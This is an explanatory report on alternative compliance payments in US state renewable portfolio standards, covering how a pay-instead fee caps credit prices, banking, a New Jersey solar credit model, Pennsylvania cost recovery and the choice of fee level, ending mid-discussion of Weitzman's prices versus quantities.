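# Alternative compliance payments in US renewable portfolio standards: how a pay-instead fee becomes a price ceiling, and what that means for a fee on AI safety obligations

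## How a renewable mandate, a credit and a pay-instead fee fit together

A renewable portfolio standard (RPS) is a US state law that requires companies selling electricity to cover a set share of their sales with renewable generation. In most states the share rises from year to year. Sellers show compliance by handing in credits, each of which stands for one megawatt-hour (MWh) of renewable electricity. Many states let a seller pay a fixed amount for each credit it lacks. A seller that makes this alternative compliance payment (ACP) has met its legal obligation. The ACP also puts a rough ceiling on the price of a credit, because sellers can pay it instead of buying credits that cost more.

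*U.S. State Electricity Resource Standards* (Barbose, June 2026), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's yearly survey, counts 27 states plus the District of Columbia with renewable portfolio standards. Sixteen of them have a final target of at least half of retail sales, though most states currently require between 10 and 40%. Developers added about 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 to serve state renewable and clean-electricity standards, roughly a third of all US renewable capacity added that year. Non-hydro renewable generation grew by 836 terawatt-hours between 2000 and 2025, and the standards required 332 of those. Barbose warns that some of the growth would have happened anyway, so it is hard to say how much the laws caused. Compliance cost customers an average of about 5% of their electricity bills, ranging from under 1% in seven states to over 10% in four.

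### Who owes credits, and what a credit is

The obligation falls on the supplier, meaning the utility or competitive retailer that sells power to the end customer, and not on the generator. In its *Background Document on the Proposed Regulation* (2001), the Massachusetts Division of Energy Resources applied the rule to competitive retailers and to the distribution utilities that serve customers who have not picked a retailer. It did not cover municipal utilities unless they opened their territory to competition. *Introduction to the Renewable Energy Portfolio Standard*, a guide by Maryland legislative staff (Bond and Foxworth 2024), gives a longer list for that state, which includes investor-owned, cooperative and municipal utilities along with aggregators, brokers and marketers. Maryland also has several exemptions, including one for industrial process load above 300,000 MWh a year to a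 single customer.

Nobody can trace power from a particular wind farm to a particular customer, because all generation mixes on the grid. A credit solves this by separating the proof of renewable origin from the electricity. A wind farm that generates one MWh sells the power into the wholesale market and sells the credit separately, perhaps to a supplier two states away. The supplier retires the credit when it uses it to meet its obligation, so nobody can sell or count it again.

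That only works if someone keeps an accurate register. In PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid region that includes Maryland, an electronic registry creates one credit with a unique serial number for each MWh. New England has its own registry, the Generation Information System, which the region's power pool was building when Massachusetts designed its RPS. The Massachusetts Division compared it with two other ways of proving compliance. Contracts and receipts looked cumbersome and costly. A credit valid only in Massachusetts would have had a very small market with few trades, and would have done little to stop sellers counting the same MWh in two states. The Division chose the regional system because it recorded every generator's output, fuel and emissions, which suited several states' rules at once.

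### Tiers, carve-outs and banking

Most obligations are divided into tiers (Massachusetts calls them classes), each with its own eligible sources, percentage and fee, which is the ACP's rate in dollars per MWh. A carve-out is a share of a tier that legislators reserve for one technology. Under the Maryland schedule that Bond and Foxworth printed in September 2024, the total obligation for 2026 was 40.5% of sales. Tier 2, which is large hydropower, accounted for 2.5 percentage points and Tier 1 for the other 38. Tier 1 included carve-outs of 8 points for solar, 0.5 for new geothermal systems and 2.61 for offshore wind, which left 26.89 points for any Tier 1 source.

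Fees differ widely across these parts. For 2025, the Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources, as the Division is now called, lists $40 per MWh for Class I (the main tier for new renewable plants), $35 for Class II and $244 for the second solar carve-out. A supplier 1,000 credits short pays $40,000 in Class I and $244,000 in the solar carve-out.

Banking means keeping surplus credits for a later compliance year, and states differ in how freely they allow it. The *Compliance Procedures for Retail Electricity Suppliers* in the Code of Massachusetts Regulations let a supplier bank a Class I surplus of up to 30% of that year's requirement, which it must use within the next two years. The cap for solar carve-outs is 10%. The state's regulators dropped banking from their draft in November 2000 because they thought it was not worth the paperwork, then restored it a year later after market participants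 argued that it would help suppliers sign long-term contracts. They also barred suppliers from transferring banked surpluses to anyone else, and one utility praised the limits as a guard against hoarding. In Maryland, each credit is valid for five years (three, until a 2024 law), and its holder may sell or use it at any time during that period.

### One compliance year, with numbers

A compliance year runs from January to December. The supplier buys credits during the year without knowing exactly how many it will need, because the obligation is a percentage of its full-year sales. After December, the Massachusetts Department calculates each supplier's final sales before trading in that year's credits closes, so a supplier that is short still has time to buy more. The supplier files by July 1, and an authorised representative certifies that nobody has sold the credits elsewhere or used them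 to satisfy another state's law. According to Barbose, results are usually published six months to two years after the compliance year ends.

In 2025, the Massachusetts Class I requirement was 27% and the fee was $40. A supplier that sold 1,000,000 MWh that year would have had a little over 2% of the state's total of 44.8 million MWh. This example ignores carve-outs and other classes.

| Line in the filing | Amount |
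|---|---|
| Retail sales | 1,000,000 MWh |
| Requirement at 27% | 270,000 credits |
| Credits retired | 250,000 |
| Shortfall | 20,000 |
| Payment at $40 each | $800,000 |

The supplier sends the $800,000 to the Massachusetts Clean Energy Center, a public body that holds ACP money in a separate account, and attaches the receipt to its filing. The Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources then divides the payment by the fee and issues 20,000 "alternative compliance credits", each of which it defines as equivalent to one ordinary credit. Together with the supplier's 250,000 ordinary credits, these bring the total to 270,000, and the supplier is in full compliance.

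This supplier's compliance is 100%, but its achievement is 92.6% because Barbose counts only retired credits toward achievement. A state could, in principle, report perfect compliance in a year when its suppliers retired no credits.

### How the payment differs from a fine, a waiver and a cost cap

If the same supplier filed its 250,000 credits and paid nothing, it would be in breach, which Massachusetts treats quite differently from an ACP. Glacial Energy, a retailer, did not meet its 2014 obligations. According to the *Notice of RPS/APS Non-Compliance by Glacial Energy of Massachusetts* (2015) from NEPOOL GIS, the New England registry, the Department served a notice of non-compliance in September 2015, effective from July 2. The notice was to stand until the company had met its 2014 obligations and submitted a plan for the next three years. Glacial therefore still owed its 2014 obligations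 after the sanction, whereas an ACP would have discharged them.

The rules for the state's other standards support the same conclusion. Under the Code of Massachusetts Regulations for Class II, the Department may publish the notice and leave it up until the supplier returns to compliance, and the supplier must file a three-year plan. Under the Code's parallel rule for alternative energy, the Department also refers its findings for possible suspension or revocation of the supplier's licence. Competitive retailers post financial security of between $100,000 and $1 million, which the Department can draw on after a default. None of these sanctions applies to a supplier that pays the fee on time. A programme can have fines as well as an ACP. The Clean Air Task Force (2025) lists both for Massachusetts's clean energy standard, a broader mandate that runs beside the RPS, with civil penalties for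 non-compliance and an ACP of $35 per MWh for suppliers that prefer to pay.

In everyday use, the line between a penalty and a lawful alternative blurs. Bond and Foxworth describe Maryland's ACP as both a penalty for missing the requirement and an alternative for times when credits are scarce. A supplier may well feel the payment as a penalty, but legally it had a choice between two lawful options, at a price it could look up beforehand. Massachusetts long had its regulator publish the rate by January 31 of the compliance year so that suppliers could do this.

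A waiver, which requires a regulator's decision, releases a supplier from some or all of its shortfall without payment. Barbose notes that one New Mexico utility has repeatedly received waivers of its solar and small-scale generation requirements. A deferral moves the shortfall into a later year. A supplier needs no permission to pay the ACP. When Massachusetts consulted on its rule, several commenters wanted suppliers to show a good-faith effort to buy credits before they could pay. The Massachusetts Division of Energy Resources refused in its *Summary of Public Comments and Agency Responses* (2002), saying this would burden suppliers without improving compliance.

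A cap on total programme cost limits what the whole mandate may cost customers, typically by relaxing the target when spending reaches a set level. An ACP limits only the price of each MWh, so the most customers can pay is the fee times the percentage times sales, which grows with the percentage even if the fee never changes. In the worked filing, that maximum is $10.8 million, or $10.80 for each MWh sold, with no credits and the fee paid on the whole obligation. At a 40% requirement and the same fee, it would be $16 for each MWh sold. In 2001, Massachusetts regulators calculated the maximum for a household with a $60 monthly bill as about 25 cents in 2003 and about $1 in 2009, a fourfold increase due entirely to the requirement rising from 1% to 4%.

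Delaware has both an ACP and a "freeze" on its renewable target. According to *Renewable Energy Portfolio Standards*, a page from the state's environment department (DNREC), the ACP sets the maximum price a utility may pay for a credit, while the freeze halts the annual rise in the target if a utility cannot meet at least 15% of its requirement two years running. The department presents the freeze as a way to control costs, though it is not quite a cost cap because it depends on the quantity of credits, not the amount of money spent.

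### Why regulators added the payment

The ACP came out of the restructuring of electricity markets in the late 1990s, when states opened retail supply to competition. In Massachusetts, the 1997 restructuring act also ordered the RPS. Under retail competition, suppliers mostly buy credits separately from power, which exposes them to changes in the credit market. Utilities in other states tend to sign long contracts that bundle credits with power.

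The Massachusetts Division of Energy Resources' *Preliminary RPS Design Proposal* (November 2000) had a section on penalties but did not yet include an alternative compliance payment. It suggested a financial penalty of three times the average market value of renewable generation, but said the agency would need new legislation to impose any financial sanction. Such a penalty also could not have held the market price down, because it would have risen whenever that price did.

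A month later the agency's consultants delivered their cost forecast, *Massachusetts Renewable Portfolio Standard Cost Analysis Report* (Smith, Cory and colleagues, 2000). They estimated that the RPS would raise the average retail rate by about 0.3% in 2003 and 2.0% in 2012, but cautioned against relying too heavily on these figures because the technologies and transactions had almost no precedent at scale in the Northeast. They also expected landfill gas to meet about 84% of renewable demand in the first year, which left little margin if its supply fell short.

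The ACP appeared in the proposed rule of October 2001, at $50 per MWh for 2003 with annual adjustment for inflation. The Massachusetts Division's published reasons for it were about prices, though a payment that suppliers choose may also have been easier to adopt than a sanction the agency had no power to impose. The Division wanted to protect consumers from price spikes in unforeseen circumstances. It also wrote that, although its cost study had resolved most concerns about the normal price of renewable power, there remained "legitimate concerns about market power abuse" in the trading of credits. When the law fixes how much everyone must buy, whoever holds the last credits can charge a very high price because buyers have no alternative.

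Comments on the proposal were split. Some companies disputed that the 1997 act allowed such a payment. The Massachusetts Division replied that it had authority to promote new renewable plants while shielding consumers from unreasonable costs, and that this mattered most while the new registry was getting established. One retailer wanted the ACP removed because it would give developers a reason to delay. Two energy companies thought $50 was too low and warned that the RPS would then work as a tax, with too few plants built. Enron supported the ACP but proposed a fee that floated at perhaps 20% above the market price. The Division rejected this because it would be hard to administer and would create uncertainty from year to year.

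The Division reasoned that the fee should be higher than the expected cost of ordinary compliance, because a payment produces no renewable electricity in the year it covers and so delays the benefits the legislature wanted. Some people feared that suppliers would pay the fee without looking for renewable power. The Division predicted that suppliers would generally find credits for less than the $50 fee, which would keep them from paying it too often. The agency issued its first rules in 2002, according to Patrick Woodcock, a later commissioner, and the fee applied from the 2003 compliance year. Inflation adjustments raised it to $71.57 by 2020, before the state began to cut it.

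## How a supplier chooses between buying and paying, and why the fee caps the credit price

A supplier saves money by buying a credit when it costs less than the fee, and by paying the fee when the credit costs more. Massachusetts regulators relied on this comparison when they predicted that suppliers would seldom pay the $50 fee.

The supplier in the worked filing was 20,000 credits short, with a fee of $40 per credit. If brokers offer credits at $38, buying them all costs $760,000 and saves $40,000. At $41 they would cost $820,000, so the supplier saves money by paying the $800,000 fee instead. In practice, offers come in lots at different prices. The supplier buys the cheapest first, stops when the next lot costs more than $40 per credit, and pays the fee on the remaining shortfall.

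### From one supplier to the whole market

Suppose the suppliers in a state together owe Q credits and the fee is F. Generators offer more credits at higher prices, because a higher price makes more expensive projects worth building and running. Let C be the price at which generators would offer exactly Q.

If C is below F, suppliers buy all Q credits and the price settles at C. If C is above F, the price cannot rise above F, because suppliers would pay the fee instead of buying credits. At any price below F, there are too few credits for every supplier, and those left short would bid slightly more to avoid paying the full fee. The price therefore settles at F, and suppliers retire the credits generators offer at that price and pay the fee for the rest. In both cases the market price is the lower of C and F.

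In an invented example, generators offer 4 million credits at a price of zero and another 200,000 for each dollar the price rises.

| Requirement | Fee | Price at which supply meets the requirement | Market price | Credits retired | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $40 | $30 | $30 | 10 million | none |
| 13 million | $40 | $45 | $40 | 12 million | $40 million |
| 10 million | $25 | $30 | $25 | 9 million | $25 million |

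If the state requires 10 million credits and they sell for $30 each, raising the fee from $40 to $60 would have no effect, because buying credits is already cheaper than paying the fee. If the state cut the fee to $25, suppliers would buy a million fewer credits and pay the fee instead.

The demand curve for credits is vertical at the required quantity, Q, because the law fixes that quantity whatever the price. At the fee, F, the curve turns and runs flat back to the price axis. If suppliers could not pay the fee instead of buying credits, the vertical part would have no upper limit, which is the market-power problem that worried Massachusetts regulators in 2001.

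Close to the deadline, supply becomes vertical too, because the year's generation is over and nobody can produce another credit for it. If suppliers hold fewer credits than they need, the price goes to F. If they hold more, and the surplus expires, a spare credit is worth nothing. A small change in the weather can determine whether there is a shortage or a surplus. In *ADAPT*, a paper on redesigning these markets, Khazaei, Coulon and Powell compare this step in demand to a cliff and blame it for volatile prices that make renewable investment risky.

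The price ceiling also depends on the payment ending the supplier's obligation. Coulon, Khazaei and Powell (2015) point out in *SMART-SREC* that a supplier that pays in New Jersey's solar credit market does not owe an extra credit the following year, whereas many carbon markets require companies to make up missing allowances. Suppose a state charged $40 and also demanded the missing credit a year later, when credits were likely to cost $20. Failing to buy would then cost almost $60, and suppliers would bid credits up towards that price.

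### What a credit is worth before the deadline

Most trading happens months before anyone knows whether the year will end in shortage or surplus. If credits cannot be banked, a credit will be worth either the fee or nothing at the deadline, so its value today is roughly the fee multiplied by the probability of a shortage. With a $40 fee and a 60% chance of a shortage, a credit is worth about $24.

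Trading pushes the price towards $24. A trader who buys a credit at $20 can expect to get $24 for it on average, so traders buy and the price rises. At $30, holders do better to sell now than to wait, so the price falls. The formula needs a small discount for time, which lowers the $24 to about $23.76 at 2% interest with six months to run. It also assumes that traders do not mind risk. A supplier that wants to be sure of its cost might pay more than $24, while a developer with loan repayments to make might accept less.

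Coulon and colleagues took the formula from research on carbon markets, where the regulator fixes the supply of allowances and demand is uncertain because nobody knows how much companies will emit. In a credit market, the regulator fixes demand and supply is uncertain, because it depends on how much the wind blows and on how many projects open and when. If a calm autumn raises the chance of a shortage from 60% to 85%, the credit price rises from $24 to $34, even though the fee and the requirement have not changed.

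So a fee can influence credit prices even when they are well below it. A credit is worth $24 only because it might save someone $40 later. If the fee rose to $80 and the chance of needing the credit stayed at 60%, the credit would be worth $48. But a higher price draws out more supply, which would probably lower that chance and leave the credit's price between $24 and $48.

### What banking adds

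A credit that stays valid for several years can be used at any of several deadlines. Coulon and colleagues calculate its value at each deadline by multiplying that year's fee by the chance that suppliers will have run out of credits by then, and discounting the result back to today. In their formula, the credit's price is the highest of these values.

Take a credit just before this year's deadline, with a constant fee of $40 and interest at 5%.

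| Deadline | Chance of a shortage | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| This year | 10% | $4.00 |
| Next year | 50% | $19.05 |
| The year after | 70% | $25.40 |

Without banking, the credit would trade at about $4. Banking raises its value to at least $25.40, because its owner can hold it for two years. The true value is a little higher because the owner does not have to commit now, and the credit brings $40 at once if this year turns out short. The paper's solution method accounts for this by comparing, at each deadline, the credit's immediate value with its value if kept.

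Banking also changes which fee acts as the ceiling. Suppose the fee is $40 this year and $60 next year, and everyone expects a shortage next year. A bankable credit is then worth about $57 today, so a supplier that owes credits would rather pay $40 now and keep the credit. The ceiling is therefore the highest discounted fee over the credit's remaining life. Where the fee falls every year, as New Jersey's solar fee was due to, the ceiling is the current fee. Some states also prevent suppliers from paying the fee in order to save credits. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Alternative Energy Portfolio Standards Act* (2004) lets a supplier bank only credits beyond what it needed that year, and only if it has complied in all previous years.

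### A model fitted to New Jersey's solar credits

New Jersey opened its solar credit market in 2007 and changed the rules twice in the next five years. A 2008 law raised the fee for the 2009 energy year from $300 to $711 and extended a credit's life from one year to three. Builders responded, and installed solar capacity grew from under 10 megawatts in 2005 to more than 950 by the end of 2012. The price of a credit fell from over $600 in mid-2011 to under $100 in late 2012. A 2012 law raised the 2014 requirement from 772,000 credits to about 1.7 million, cut that year's fee from $625 to $339 and extended a credit's life to five years.

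Coulon and colleagues built their model on this market partly because the state publishes the number of credits issued each month. The model has two halves. One is the banking formula, which turns the fees, the requirements and the odds of a shortage into a price. The other describes how many credits solar owners produce, with a seasonal pattern, random noise and an underlying growth rate that depends on past prices. The fitted equation for that rate is:

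growth rate = −0.015 + 0.00127 × (credit price ten months earlier, in dollars)

The −0.015 is not statistically different from zero, so the data contain no evidence that solar would have grown in those years without the credit price. At a credit price of $300, the growth rate is about 0.37, which compounds to about 44% a year. At $700 it is 0.88, or about 140% a year. The paper cautions that the market grew from a very low base and that such rates should slow as it matures.

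The credit price and the amount of solar construction depend on each other. A high price today leads to more panels next year, which makes a shortage less likely and so lowers today's price. The researchers therefore start at the credit's expiry date, when it is worth either the fee or zero, and work backwards month by month to find the one price consistent with the construction it would cause.

They estimated the growth equation from monthly data for July 2008 to March 2014. Then they entered the actual credit totals and the rules in force at each date, and compared the resulting prices with market prices. They did this under three assumptions about how long builders take to respond to prices.

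| | Market | No delay | 5 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price change, 2011 to 2012 | −52% | −29% | −32% | −37% |
| Price change, 2012 to 2013 | −70% | −52% | −69% | −85% |
| Price change, 2013 to 2014 | +47% | −11% | +42% | +110% |
| Average error in price level, 2007–14 | | 54% | 36% | 32% |

The ten-month delay, which fitted the generation data best, also gives the smallest average error in price levels, but it overshoots the later swings, which the five-month delay tracks much better. An average error of about a third is large. The authors reply that they fitted the model only to generation, not to prices, and that it gets the direction and rough timing right.

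With the ten-month delay, the model's errors are 4% in 2010 and 7% in 2011, when credits were scarce and prices stayed close to the fee. Almost any model with a ceiling would do well in those years. The error is 72% in 2012 and over 40% in the next two years. The test is also not a forecast, because it uses the actual credit totals and the same years that supplied the growth equation. New Jersey's record supports the mechanism quite well, including the ceiling and the jump in prices when the fee rose in 2008, but it gives much less support for using the model to predict a price a year ahead.

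Coulon and colleagues also used the model to simulate other rules, with 10,000 runs for each. With no banking and the usual all-or-nothing fee, prices hit zero at slightly more than half of the compliance dates. Allowing banking almost removed that risk. But in simulations that began with a surplus of a million credits, roughly New Jersey's position in 2013, banking let suppliers use the old credits, and prices stayed low. Under the state's actual requirement schedule, the chance that installed solar kept up with the target was then zero in the early years.

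Their alternative is a sloped fee. In one version, suppliers pay the full fee per missing credit if they hand in at least 10% less than the requirement, half of it if they hand in exactly the requirement, and nothing once they are 10% above. If the full fee is $40, the sloped fee is $30 a credit when the market is 5% short and $10 when it is 5% over. This also nearly eliminated zero prices, without any banking, in the simulation with a balanced start and a steadily growing requirement. The risk of a collapse came back under the state's actual schedule, which grows slowly in later years. Khazaei and colleagues also prove that, for any given number of credits handed in, suppliers pay at least as much in total under a slope as under the cliff.

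These models describe the market as a whole. *Optimal Behaviour in Solar Renewable Energy Certificate (SREC) Markets* (2019) instead models a single regulated firm that can generate its own solar power as well as trade, and that pays a penalty for each certificate it lacks. Besides buying certificates or paying the penalty, such a firm can build solar capacity, but it has to decide whether to build long before it knows the year's final price.

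### When the fee on paper is not the fee the supplier faces

So far a dollar spent on a credit and a dollar spent on the fee have cost the supplier the same, but the costs differ when it can pass only one of them on to its customers.

Pennsylvania's act lets distribution utilities, the companies that run the local wires, recover the cost of credits "on a full and current basis" through an automatic charge on customers' bills. The act sets the payment at $45 for each missing credit outside the solar carve-out but does not specify who bears it. The Pennsylvania Code, which contains the state's regulations, provides that the costs of these payments "may not be recoverable from ratepayers". A utility that buys a credit for $44 can therefore recover the full cost from its customers, but if it pays the fee instead, its owners bear the $45.

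Let k be the share of credit costs that the supplier bears itself, and f the share of the fee. The supplier buys credits as long as k times the credit price is less than f times the fee, so its effective ceiling is the fee multiplied by f/k. If the two shares are equal, the ceiling is the published fee. If the supplier bears all of the fee and half the cost of credits, a $45 fee creates a $90 ceiling. If it bears some of the fee but none of the cost of credits, as in Pennsylvania, the fee does not limit what it would pay for credits. Any limit would have to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator that questions extravagant purchases. A utility that can pass on both costs in full has no money at stake in the choice, and might pay the fee even when credits are cheaper.

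The act's recovery clause covers distribution utilities, but competitive retailers in Pennsylvania have to recover their costs through the prices they offer, in competition with each other. For them, $45 is therefore much closer to a real ceiling. Buyers in a single market can thus face different effective fees, and in a severe shortage those with the highest fees would get the credits.

Under the act, Pennsylvania's regulator must also modify the obligation, or recommend that legislators remove it, if credits are not reasonably available in sufficient quantities. It must first consider whether suppliers made a good-faith effort to buy. A supplier that still has to pay could therefore, in principle, have bought credits. This makes the bar on recovery easier to justify, and it makes the payment more like a penalty than it is in Massachusetts, where regulators rejected a good-faith test.

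In the compliance year that ended in May 2025, every Pennsylvania distribution utility met its obligation entirely with credits. Alternative compliance payments for the whole state came to under $100,000, while spending on credits was about $702 million. These figures are consistent with the incentive but do not prove that it caused the result, because credits in every tier traded below the fee that year, so a supplier simply choosing the cheaper option would also have bought credits. The few competitive retailers that paid the $45 fee are harder to explain, since Tier I credits averaged about $34 on the spot market. It seems more likely that they missed deadlines or ran short of cash than that they chose to pay.

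The act sets the state's solar payment at 200% of the average market value of solar credits sold during the year, with an adjustment for rebates. This fee is always above the average price, so buying credits is nearly always cheaper than paying it. But it does not cap the credit price, because if scarcity doubled the price, the fee would double too.

Tax treatment could make a supplier willing to pay more than the fee for credits. US federal law generally denies a deduction for fines paid to a government, while credits are an ordinary business cost. If the tax authorities treated a $40 payment as a fine, a supplier taxed at 21% would be better off buying credits at any price up to about $50.60, which is about $40 after the deduction. If both are deductible, tax doesn't affect the choice.

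Transaction costs usually have the opposite effect, lowering the price a supplier will pay for a credit. A supplier that buys credits has to find a seller, agree terms and move the credits through the registry, while paying the fee takes one transfer and a receipt. If buying costs a dollar a credit in time and brokerage, the supplier will pay at most $39 for a credit when the fee is $40. The transaction cost per credit is highest for a retailer that needs only a few dozen. Reputation can offset this, since Pennsylvania publishes the names of suppliers that paid the fee and a company that advertises green power would not want to be on the list. Nobody appears to have measured either effect, and both are probably small compared with the effect cost recovery can have.

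### The ceiling against recorded prices

Barbose tracks credit prices in the main markets, and in two of them the fee clearly limits the price. Class I credits in New England stayed near $40 over the past year, just below the fees in Massachusetts and Connecticut. Several New England states draw on the same pool of credits, so the price reflects more than one fee. Under the single-year formula, a price within a dollar of a $40 fee means that traders put the chance of a shortage above 97%. Transaction costs would account for some of the remaining gap. Barbose's prices are also midpoints between buyers' bids and sellers' asking prices, and sellers may well have been asking almost exactly the fee.

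Maryland's solar credits are the other case. The state required suppliers to cover 6.2% of their 2024 sales with solar, a high share compared with other states, and many fell short. Barbose reports that the low solar fee caps the credit price at $55 in 2025 and $45 in 2026. If the shortage continues, the price should fall by about $10 between those years even if the cost of building a solar farm doesn't change.

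Elsewhere in the mid-Atlantic region, credits for the main tier trade below the ceiling, and their price moves with supply and demand. It fell by about $10 in the first half of 2025 and ended the year around $25. Barbose traces part of the fall to New Jersey, where legislators froze the 2026 requirement at its 2025 level. A smaller Q lowers the price at which supply meets it. The timing also fits the banking formula, because a credit issued in 2025 loses value when a shortage in 2026 becomes less likely. In New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Virginia, where the solar carve-outs are small and heavily oversupplied, the fee has little effect on the price.

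Washington, DC is a harder case for the buy-or-pay rule, although its 2025 credit prices and fee payments are consistent with it. The Public Service Commission of the District of Columbia (2026) reports that in the 2025 compliance year, suppliers paid an average of about $407 for a solar credit when the fee was $460. Only three of the 47 suppliers paid any fees, for a total of $145,730, down from $3.9 million the year before. At $460 each, that would cover about 317 missing credits, compared with 379,947 retired.

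By the end of 2025 the District had certified about 374 megawatts of solar, and the commission estimated that the year's requirement called for about 293. Under the single-year formula, a surplus that large should have pushed the credit price towards zero, but credits were expensive. Barbose attributes the high price to the difficulty of meeting the target with solar panels inside the city. Banking may reconcile that explanation with the surplus. Credits last five years and the solar requirement is due to reach 15% by 2041, so a credit that nobody needs now may be valuable in a year or two. Legislators also removed 2,206 systems outside the District from the programme at the start of 2025, though the credits those systems had already earned remain valid. Year-end capacity also overstates the year's supply, because a panel certified in November produces few credits by the end of December.

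Spot prices have since fallen, as expected with a surplus. The commission reported in May 2026 that the District's solar credits were trading below $380.

### Why the average price paid can sit below the ceiling

The $407 is an average over all the credits that suppliers used in 2025, including some they may have bought or contracted for earlier. The ceiling applies to a credit's price at the time of purchase, which can differ a good deal from that average when suppliers buy in advance.

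Suppose a supplier signed a contract three years ago for 60% of its credits at $25 each, and buys the other 40% today at $39, a dollar below the fee. Its average cost of $30.60 makes the fee look far from binding, even though the last credit it bought cost almost as much as paying the fee.

In Pennsylvania, spot prices have differed widely from what suppliers paid for the credits they retired. In the 2025 compliance year, Tier II credits averaged $36.43 on the spot market, while the credits suppliers retired had cost them $26.92 on average. Tier II prices had climbed from under $4 in 2020, after legislators restricted the tier to plants within the state, and many suppliers were still using credits from older multi-year purchases. The gap reverses when prices fall. In 2015, solar credits averaged about $32 on the spot market, while suppliers had paid nearly $79 for those they retired.

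Long contracts can be cheaper for another reason. A developer that sells year by year risks a price collapse like New Jersey's in 2012, and its lenders know this. It may therefore accept a fixed $30 for ten years instead of an uncertain price that averages $33. Some credits have no separate price because the supplier generated the power itself or bought power and credits together, and Pennsylvania leaves these out of its average. Whether a fee is binding shows in the spot price shortly before the deadline, together with the number of credits for which suppliers paid the fee instead of buying.

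## Choosing the level of the fee

A new wind or solar farm earns money by selling electricity and, in many regions, by selling capacity, which is a commitment to be available when the grid needs power. If that income does not cover the cost of building and running the farm, credits have to make up the difference. A fee below that difference keeps the credit price too low for the farm to be worth building.

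### The gap that credits have to fill

Suppose a new project costs $85 per MWh over its life, including a return for its investors, and earns $50 per MWh from energy and capacity, leaving a gap of $35 per MWh.

With a $25 fee, the project loses $10 on every MWh even if credits always trade at the ceiling. Nobody builds it, and suppliers pay the fee instead. With a $40 fee, the project breaks even only if its credits sell for $35 on average, which is close to the ceiling. A $70 fee leaves room for some years of low credit prices.

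Under the single-year formula, credits are worth $35 only if the chance of a shortage is at least $35 divided by the fee.

| Fee | Most the project can earn per MWh | Chance of shortage it needs | Most customers can pay per MWh sold, at a 27% requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $75 | impossible | $6.75 |
| $40 | $90 | 88% | $10.80 |
| $70 | $120 | 50% | $18.90 |

If anyone is free to build, developers will keep adding projects until the expected credit price falls to about $35, whether the fee is $40 or $70. Customers therefore pay about the same on average under either fee, but the higher fee gets the state closer to its target. Suppliers are short in seven years out of eight with the $40 fee and in one year out of two with the $70 fee. The higher fee also makes bills swing more from year to year. These results assume that credits expire each year and that developers do not mind risk.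 Letting suppliers save credits for later years would smooth the swings.

Recent figures allow a rough version of this calculation. The US Energy Information Administration's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of plants entering service in 2031 at $58.33 per MWh for large solar farms, $56.75 for onshore wind and $118.79 for offshore wind. *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), an annual comparison by the investment bank Lazard, gives unsubsidized ranges of $40 to $98 for large solar farms and $37 to $99 for onshore wind, with midpoints of $69 and $68.

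Revenue figures are harder to find. *The Rising Cost of Pennsylvania's Alternative Energy Portfolio Standards* (2026) estimates that credits add about $29 per MWh, or 65 to 75%, to what the main tier's generators earn in the wholesale market, which implies wholesale revenue of roughly $39 to $45 per MWh. The estimate covers existing plants of many kinds and may leave out capacity payments. The report comes from the Commonwealth Foundation, an advocacy group that wants the state to repeal its mandate.

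If revenue is $42, the gap is about $16 using EIA's average cost for solar, $27 using Lazard's midpoint, and $56 using the top of Lazard's range. The fee has to cover the gap for the most expensive project the state needs to meet its requirement, so a fee based on the average cost would be too low. A state should also calculate the gap separately for each technology and region. EIA projects much more new onshore wind than solar in 2031, although their average costs are similar, because wind is worth more to the grid in some regions.

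The gap can also change quickly. Lazard's average cost for solar rose 18% in a year, according to Canary Media's *Clean energy still beats fossil fuels on cost, despite, well, everything*. On a midpoint of $69, that is a rise of about $10, enough to erase the margin in many fees. Federal tax credits have a larger effect, lowering Lazard's cost estimates for large solar farms and onshore wind by $17 to $26 per MWh. Bloomberg Law's *States Expedite Clean Energy Projects Amid Power Bill Outrage* (2026) reported in April that projects had to start work by July 4, 2026 to qualify for an expiring 30% investment credit. If the $85 project in the example had counted on $20 of federal support, losing it would widen the gap to $55, and a $40 fee would no longer be enough.

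### The most that customers can pay

The $10.80 maximum for a $40 fee and a 27% requirement is about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a household that uses 600 kilowatt-hours a month would pay at most $6.48. Where a state has several tiers, the total maximum is the sum of the maximums for each tier. The schedules in the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Renewable Energy Portfolio Standard* (2025) give these figures for 2026.

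| Maryland tier | Share of sales | Fee | Most it can add per MWh sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, excluding carve-outs | 26.89% | $24.75 | $6.66 |
| Solar | 8.00% | $45 | $3.60 |
| Geothermal | 0.50% | $90 | $0.45 |
| Tier 2 | 2.50% | $15 | $0.38 |
| Total, before rounding | 37.89% | | $11.08 |

Another 2.61% of sales is reserved for offshore wind, which has no fee of its own. If no offshore project is generating, suppliers must cover that share with other Tier 1 credits, which raises the total to $11.73.

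When a fee binds, this maximum is a fairly good estimate of the actual cost. In 2024, Maryland suppliers paid the fee on much of their obligation and spent about $11.18 per MWh on credits and fees, 94% of that year's maximum.

Customers can pay more than the calculation suggests where suppliers have a reason to buy credits above the fee, as Pennsylvania's utilities do. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Alternative Energy Credit Pricing* (2025) lists a highest price of $60 for a Tier I credit in the 2025 compliance year, against a fee of $45, though the average was $29.29. The Commonwealth Foundation adds that Pennsylvania's 5.9% tax on electricity sales also applies to the credit costs that suppliers pass on.

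### Whether to have a ceiling at all

The cost gap shows how high a fee must be to bring in new plants, but not whether those plants are worth their cost. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the standard starting point for that problem. It considers a regulator that does not know firms' costs and can either set a price and let firms decide how much to produce, or fix the quantity and accept whatever that costs. If costs turn out higher than expected, the price leads to too little output, while the fixed quantity includes some output that costs more than it is worth.

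Which mistake does more harm depends on how fast the cost of the next unit rises as output grows (c) and how fast the value of the next unit falls (b). In the simplest version of Weitzman's result,

advantage of a price over a quantity = σ² × (c − b) / 2c²

where σ² is the variance of the error in the regulator's estimate of costs. A price does better when c is larger than b.

In the invented market from the previous section, the cost of a credit rises by $5 with each additional million, and the 12 millionth costs $40. Suppose each credit is worth $40 to the state, and in any year all credits are equally likely to cost $10 more or $10 less than this. In an expensive year, the last 2 million credits of a 12 million requirement cost between $40 and $50 each, so the state spends $10 million more on them than they are worth. In a cheap year, the requirement leaves out 2 million credits that would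 have cost between $30 and $40 each, and the state misses $10 million in value above their cost.

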